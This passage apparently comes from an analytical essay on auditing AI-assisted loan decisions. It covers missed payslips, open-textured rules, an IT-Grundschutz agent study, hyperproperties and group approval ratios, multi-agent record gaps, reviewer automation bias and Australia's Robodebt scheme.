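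A rule outside the model stays the same when the model changes, but the amount of work it creates may change. In *SOCpilot*, the share of Claude's plans that the verifier had to edit more than doubled when only the prompt changed. If a lender's new model caused a similar jump in rejected proposals, the 40% limit would still hold, but officers would have more than twice as many files to sort out and might start confirming them without reading them. A model change matters more if the external software itself relies on that model. In the cooking game, replacing the smallest labeller with any of the others raised accuracy from 87% to at least 98%, so switching back to the smallest would make the monitor worse even though its rules stayed the same.

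An engineer can test the loan machine exhaustively by trying every input in each of its 32 states. These tests cover the transition table and the code that implements it, but they don't show whether the facts are true or whether the rule is fair to different groups.

XSOC also accepts the claim, from a 2026 article by an author at NIST, the American standards agency, that no program that enforces a policy over the space of possible inputs can be fully robust. It advises buyers to distrust any vendor who says otherwise. It is doubtful how far this applies to a check that only compares a ratio with 40%, since an engineer can prove that such a check is right for every pair of figures. But it is a serious warning for checks that interpret text. If the lender used a language model to decide whether an officer's written reason was adequate, the lender could no longer test that check exhaustively,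 and rewording the reason might change the verdict.

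## What enforcement from outside leaves unproved

The refused applicant's file passed every check in the lender's software, but on her true income of €3,300 her ratio is 39.1%, and she should have been given the loan. The software can prove that the lender applied its rule to the recorded figures, but not that the figures are true or the rule is lawful. It also helps little when a rule needs interpretation or a problem appears only across many files.

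### When the recorded facts are wrong

The check on sources missed the error because it only looks for the model's figures in the documents. To find an omission, the lender has to start from the documents and confirm that the model used each one. It has several ways to do this:

| Check | Would it catch the missed payslip? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The model must use every payslip or give a reason for leaving one out | Yes, unless an officer accepts a bad reason | Officers read the reasons |
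| Software compares the employers on the payslips with those paying into the bank account | Yes, if the second wage goes into that account | False alarms from refunds and family transfers |
| A second model reads the file | Only if it doesn't make the same mistake | About twice the model costs, and staff time for disagreements |
| The applicant confirms the income before the decision | Probably, since she knows what she earns | A delay, and little protection against figures that are too high |
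| An officer reads all the documents | Usually | Several minutes per file |

Suppose the lender gets 10,000 applications a year, and an officer takes five minutes to read each file. Reading them all would take about 833 hours, or roughly half a year's work for one person. If a 10% error in income would change the decision in only 1,500 of the files, reading just those would take 125 hours. The lender would still need to read a random sample of the rest to find larger errors.

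A second model is cheaper than an officer, but its value is harder to predict. If each model misses a payslip in 2% of files and the mistakes are independent, both will miss it in four files out of 10,000. But the same confusing layout may well cause both models to miss a payslip, in which case the number would be higher.

A wrong decision can look just like a right one in the log. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) points out that a decision record contains the data a system received, with no guarantee that the data were correct. In one of its examples, a fraudulent payment would get a risk score of 0.85 with complete data, but gets 0.62 because some of the data are out of date. That score is too low to trigger a review, and the record looks like that of an honest payment.

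Lenders have a similar problem with refusals. A lender may discover that it wrongly approved someone when she stops paying, but an applicant it wrongly refuses never gets the chance to repay, so the lender's own results don't reveal the mistake. Monitoring average incomes wouldn't help if the model had missed second payslips from the start, because the average would never change.

Evidence from the model's internals can't establish what the applicant earns. A probe might flag files where the model has probably overlooked something, which would help the lender decide which files its officers should review. But if a scanning fault had kept the second payslip from reaching the model, the model's activations would contain nothing about that payslip. The lender needs better data, and the obvious sources are the bank statements and the applicant herself.

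### When somebody has to interpret the rule

Suppose the lender counts income from a second job only if it is "reasonably regular". Software can't apply that phrase until someone defines it, for instance as three payslips in the past four months. The check then works the same way every time. But it excludes income that a teacher has earned from marking exams every June for ten years, and includes income from a temporary contract that ends next week.

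The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called such terms open-textured, meaning they are clear in ordinary cases but unsettled in borderline ones. They are common in the laws that bind lenders. Colorado, for example, requires a human review only if it is "commercially reasonable", and Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions with "similarly significant" effects. If a lender replaces such a term with a number, whoever chooses the number makes the judgement in advance for every case.

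A lender could instead have a language model interpret the term in each case. Muth and Margraf (2026), in *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits*, tested language models on comparable work, an audit under IT-Grundschutz. This is a detailed information-security method from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. The auditor lists a company's assets, such as servers and applications, and works out which depend on which. She then rates how much protection each asset needs, selects the relevant sets of security requirements, called modules, and checks whether the company meets them.

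Muth and Margraf gave this job to a system of AI agents and ran it with five different models. The documents came from a fictitious company for which the federal office has published expert answers. Those answers cover 134 assets, 881 dependencies and 3,497 requirements. Most of the results are F1 scores, which have a maximum of 100% and combine the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds.

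| Step | Who or what did it | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| List the assets | Language model | F1 of 52.3% |
| Find the dependencies | Language model | F1 of 53.8% |
| Choose the modules for each asset | Language model | F1 of 50.9% |
| Pass protection needs from one asset to another | Fixed algorithms, using the model's first ratings | No separate score |
| Decide whether the company meets each requirement | Language model | Accuracy of 32% |

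Muth and Margraf conclude that the models are excellent at extracting information but lack the logical precision that certification requires. The scores don't fit that description very well, because extraction was weak too: no model found more than 75 of the 134 assets. Ordinary software, rather than the models, also applied the strictest logic. One of its rules gives a server the highest protection need of anything that depends on it. If the model rates one business process too high, this rule passes the mistake on to every asset the process needs. This may partly explain why no model recognised more than 4.1% of the assets whose availability needed only normal protection.

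In the last step, which comes closest to interpreting a phrase such as "reasonably regular", the model has to decide whether a document proves that the company meets a requirement or merely mentions the subject. The best model was right 32% of the time. According to the expert answers, the company fully met 2,854 of the 3,497 requirements, so a program that always answered "yes" would have been right 82% of the time, though it would be useless as an auditor.

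These results favour fixed rules over a language model's verdict, but they also show that fixed rules can do little with poor inputs. They come from one invented company and from small or older models. Current models may do better, although Muth and Margraf expect real company documents to be harder. The scoring was also strict. GPT-5 mini linked the right pair of assets in 832 cases, but gave the wrong type of relationship in 581 of them.

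An auditor with access to the internals might discover that a model's verdict on "reasonably regular" depends on something irrelevant, such as the employer's name. She still couldn't learn from the activations what the phrase ought to mean. That depends on the rule's purpose and on how courts and supervisors read it, so someone with authority has to decide. The lender can make those decisions easier to audit by recording which interpretation the officer applied and why. It can also occasionally have two officers judge the same files separately to see how often they agree.

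### When every file is compliant but the pattern is not

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans. The lender approves 60 in the first group and 42 in the second, so the second group's approval rate is 0.70 times the first's. American employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. If both groups had the same chance of approval, a gap this large would occur in only about one in a hundred such samples. Yet the lender may have followed the permitted steps for all 200 applications and recorded a reason for every refusal.

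Clarkson and Schneider (2010) developed a theory of such requirements in *Hyperproperties*. An ordinary rule about traces, such as "No refusal without a recorded reason", allows some traces and forbids others, and a system obeys the rule if all its traces are allowed. A hyperproperty instead allows or forbids whole sets of traces. One of their examples is a limit on a system's average response time over all its runs, which can't be checked from a single run.

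A monitor that checks traces one at a time can't enforce a minimum ratio between two groups' approval rates. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 applicants in each group, and the monitor accepts all 200 traces. Removing the traces of 31 approved applicants from the second group leaves 29 approvals among 69 applicants, or 42%, and lowers the ratio from 1 to 0.70. The monitor still accepts every remaining trace because none of them has changed, so it can't accept the balanced set and reject the unbalanced one.

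Some hyperproperties are easier to test because two traces are enough to expose a violation, as in the earlier postcode test. Testing the approval ratio requires far more files. With six approvals out of ten in one group and four out of ten in the other, the ratio would be even lower, at 0.67, but chance alone often produces a gap that size. The lender also has to choose a period, such as three months, because later approvals could always raise the ratio again.

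Software that keeps a running count could calculate the ratio, if the lender lawfully holds data on who belongs to which group. But to correct the ratio automatically, the software would have to approve people above the 40% limit, or refuse people below it, because of their group, and treating equal applicants differently for that reason can itself be unlawful. It is better for the software to alert someone who can investigate.

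The investigator could start with the 58 refusals in the second group. Suppose she finds that the model missed a second payslip in 12 of them, that all 12 applicants were within the limit, and that the first group's refusals contain no such mistakes. Correcting the errors would raise the second group's approvals to 54 and the ratio to 0.90. In that case, much of the problem was poor extraction, and evidence from the model's internals might help explain why it affected one group more.

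If she finds no errors, the gap comes from the 40% limit itself. The lender then has to show that people above the limit default more often, which is difficult because it has made few loans to them. Whether the evidence justifies the limit is a legal judgement. The model's internals are irrelevant to that judgement, because the model read every file correctly.

### When the record is complete but doesn't explain

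Solozobov lists six things a decision record should contain: the context, the logic, the thresholds, signs of the decision's quality, any human override, and reliable information about timing and order. He then rates four kinds of system by how many of these they produce by design, without extra tools:

| Kind of system | Items produced by design |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules only | 5 of 6 |
| Trained model combined with fixed rules | 3 of 6 |
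| Trained model with a human reviewer | 1 of 6 |
| Several AI agents that delegate work to one another | 0 of 6 |

One researcher assigned these ratings on a scale he designed himself, and no experiment has tested them. The lender's current design is closest to the second row. Suppose the lender replaces its single model with a coordinating agent that gives the payslips to one agent and the bank statements to another. Solozobov identifies three breaks this design can cause in the evidence.

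He calls one of them decision diffusion. The payslip agent treats the second payslip as a duplicate, and the bank agent classifies the €300 deposit as a gift. The coordinating agent finds that the two reports agree and proposes a refusal, so no single step contains the decision to ignore the second job.

Evidence fragmentation means that the records exist but nobody can put them together. Each agent keeps its own log, perhaps without a shared case number. The instruction that led the payslip agent to discard duplicates was in its context, which the software deleted when the agent finished. The auditor can find out what the agent did, but not what authorised it.

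The remaining break is ambiguity about who is responsible. The coordinating agent had authority over the proposal but never processed the payslips, and the agent that did process them had no information that €300 would decide the case. The lender, the company that built the agents and the company that supplies the model can each blame one of the others.

Solozobov proposes that every agent record the task it received, the limits of its authority, the constraints it checked and the work it passed on, with identifiers that link these records. He expects this to improve four of the six items. The records wouldn't fully reveal the logic or thresholds behind a language model's output, and a lender can't force the supplier of a rented model to record more. He also wants fixed checks to back up the agents' stated reasons, which may not reflect how they reached their decisions.

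His rating of the logic is harder to accept. He counts a traditional model's logic as available because someone can store the weights and reproduce the output, but he rates a language model's logic as inaccessible. A lender that runs its own language model on fully repeatable software can also store the weights and reproduce the output, and reproducing the output doesn't explain it for either kind of model.

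Better records would show who authorised what, but not why the payslip agent mistook a second job for a duplicate. Evidence from the model's internals might suggest a cause, which an auditor could then test by changing the employer's name or the date on the second payslip.

### When the reviewer approves whatever the system proposes

The lender relies on its loan officer to catch much of what the software misses. *Rights-Based AI in Cyber–Physical Systems* (Niazi, Hassani and Lee, 2026) summarises research suggesting that this is risky. Studies have found that people who supervise automated systems check less carefully when they are short of time or the task is complex. They follow wrong recommendations and overlook problems that the system hasn't flagged, and the officer who confirmed this refusal did both.

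The officer may not have been at fault. Niazi and colleagues also discuss the "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash, in which an organisation holds an operator responsible for a failure he had little power to prevent. An officer who has to clear 20 files an hour, on a screen that shows only the payslip the model used, would be in that position.

A careful review and an empty one can leave the same log entries, and Solozobov acknowledges that his scheme can't distinguish them. The lender can measure how often officers catch errors by adding files with known errors to their normal work. If they correct 15 out of 50, they catch about 30% of such errors, though with a sample that small the true rate is probably between 19% and 44%. The software has to stop these test files before a letter goes out. The lender could also have officers enter their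 own income figure before they see the model's, which takes longer but makes it harder to agree without looking at the file.

Examining the model could not replace these tests, because they measure how the officers work. If the results are poor, the officers probably need more time, better screens or fewer files.

### When the rule itself is unlawful

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the software followed its rules, and the rules broke the law. The government used the scheme between 2015 and 2019 to recover welfare payments from people it suspected of under-reporting their wages. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how it worked:

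1. The software took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the fortnights of the year.
2. It compared this average with the wages the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
3. If the average was higher, the agency invited the person to prove that the reported wages were right.
4. If the person failed to do so, the agency demanded repayment.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000 in total, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She truthfully reported no wages while on benefits. Her average over 26 fortnights is A$1,000, so the software would infer A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing.

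The law required a different calculation, because the Social Security Act bases each fortnight's benefit on that fortnight's income (Manthorpe, 2021, *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program*). Manthorpe was the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. Before the scheme, staff investigated about 20,000 high-risk files a year by hand and used averaging only as a last resort. Under the automated scheme, there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating the debts and notifying people of them, according to a passage from the Royal Commission's report in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023).

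According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Royal Commission described the automation as "a system of business rules" that could not depart from its defined actions. A monitor that enforced those rules would have detected no violations.

An outside investigation also failed to stop the scheme. In April 2017, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found, on the balance of probabilities, that one official intentionally misled that investigation. It also found that in 2015 another official had misled colleagues in a different department who were preparing the proposal for a cabinet committee. An auditor who relies on an organisation to disclose its own legal advice can be deceived even if every transaction record is genuine.

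In November 2019, the Federal Court declared, in orders both sides had agreed to, that averaged tax data could not establish that the claimant, Ms Amato, owed a debt. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the number of people affected at more than 440,000 and the total redress at about A$2.4 billion.

Manthorpe found that the agency should have recorded whether each debt relied on averaging. Those records would have let it identify the affected people quickly and made the damage easier to repair. Instead, staff had to identify them manually. He also recommended that the agency not rely on income calculated solely from bank deposits unless the person expressly confirms the figure. A lender that asks applicants to confirm their income should likewise not treat silence as agreement.

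Robodebt's fault was in a readable rule, so nobody needed access to a model's internals to find it. A lawyer who compared the averaging step with the Social Security Act could have identified the problem before the scheme began, and lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and that the government consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions.
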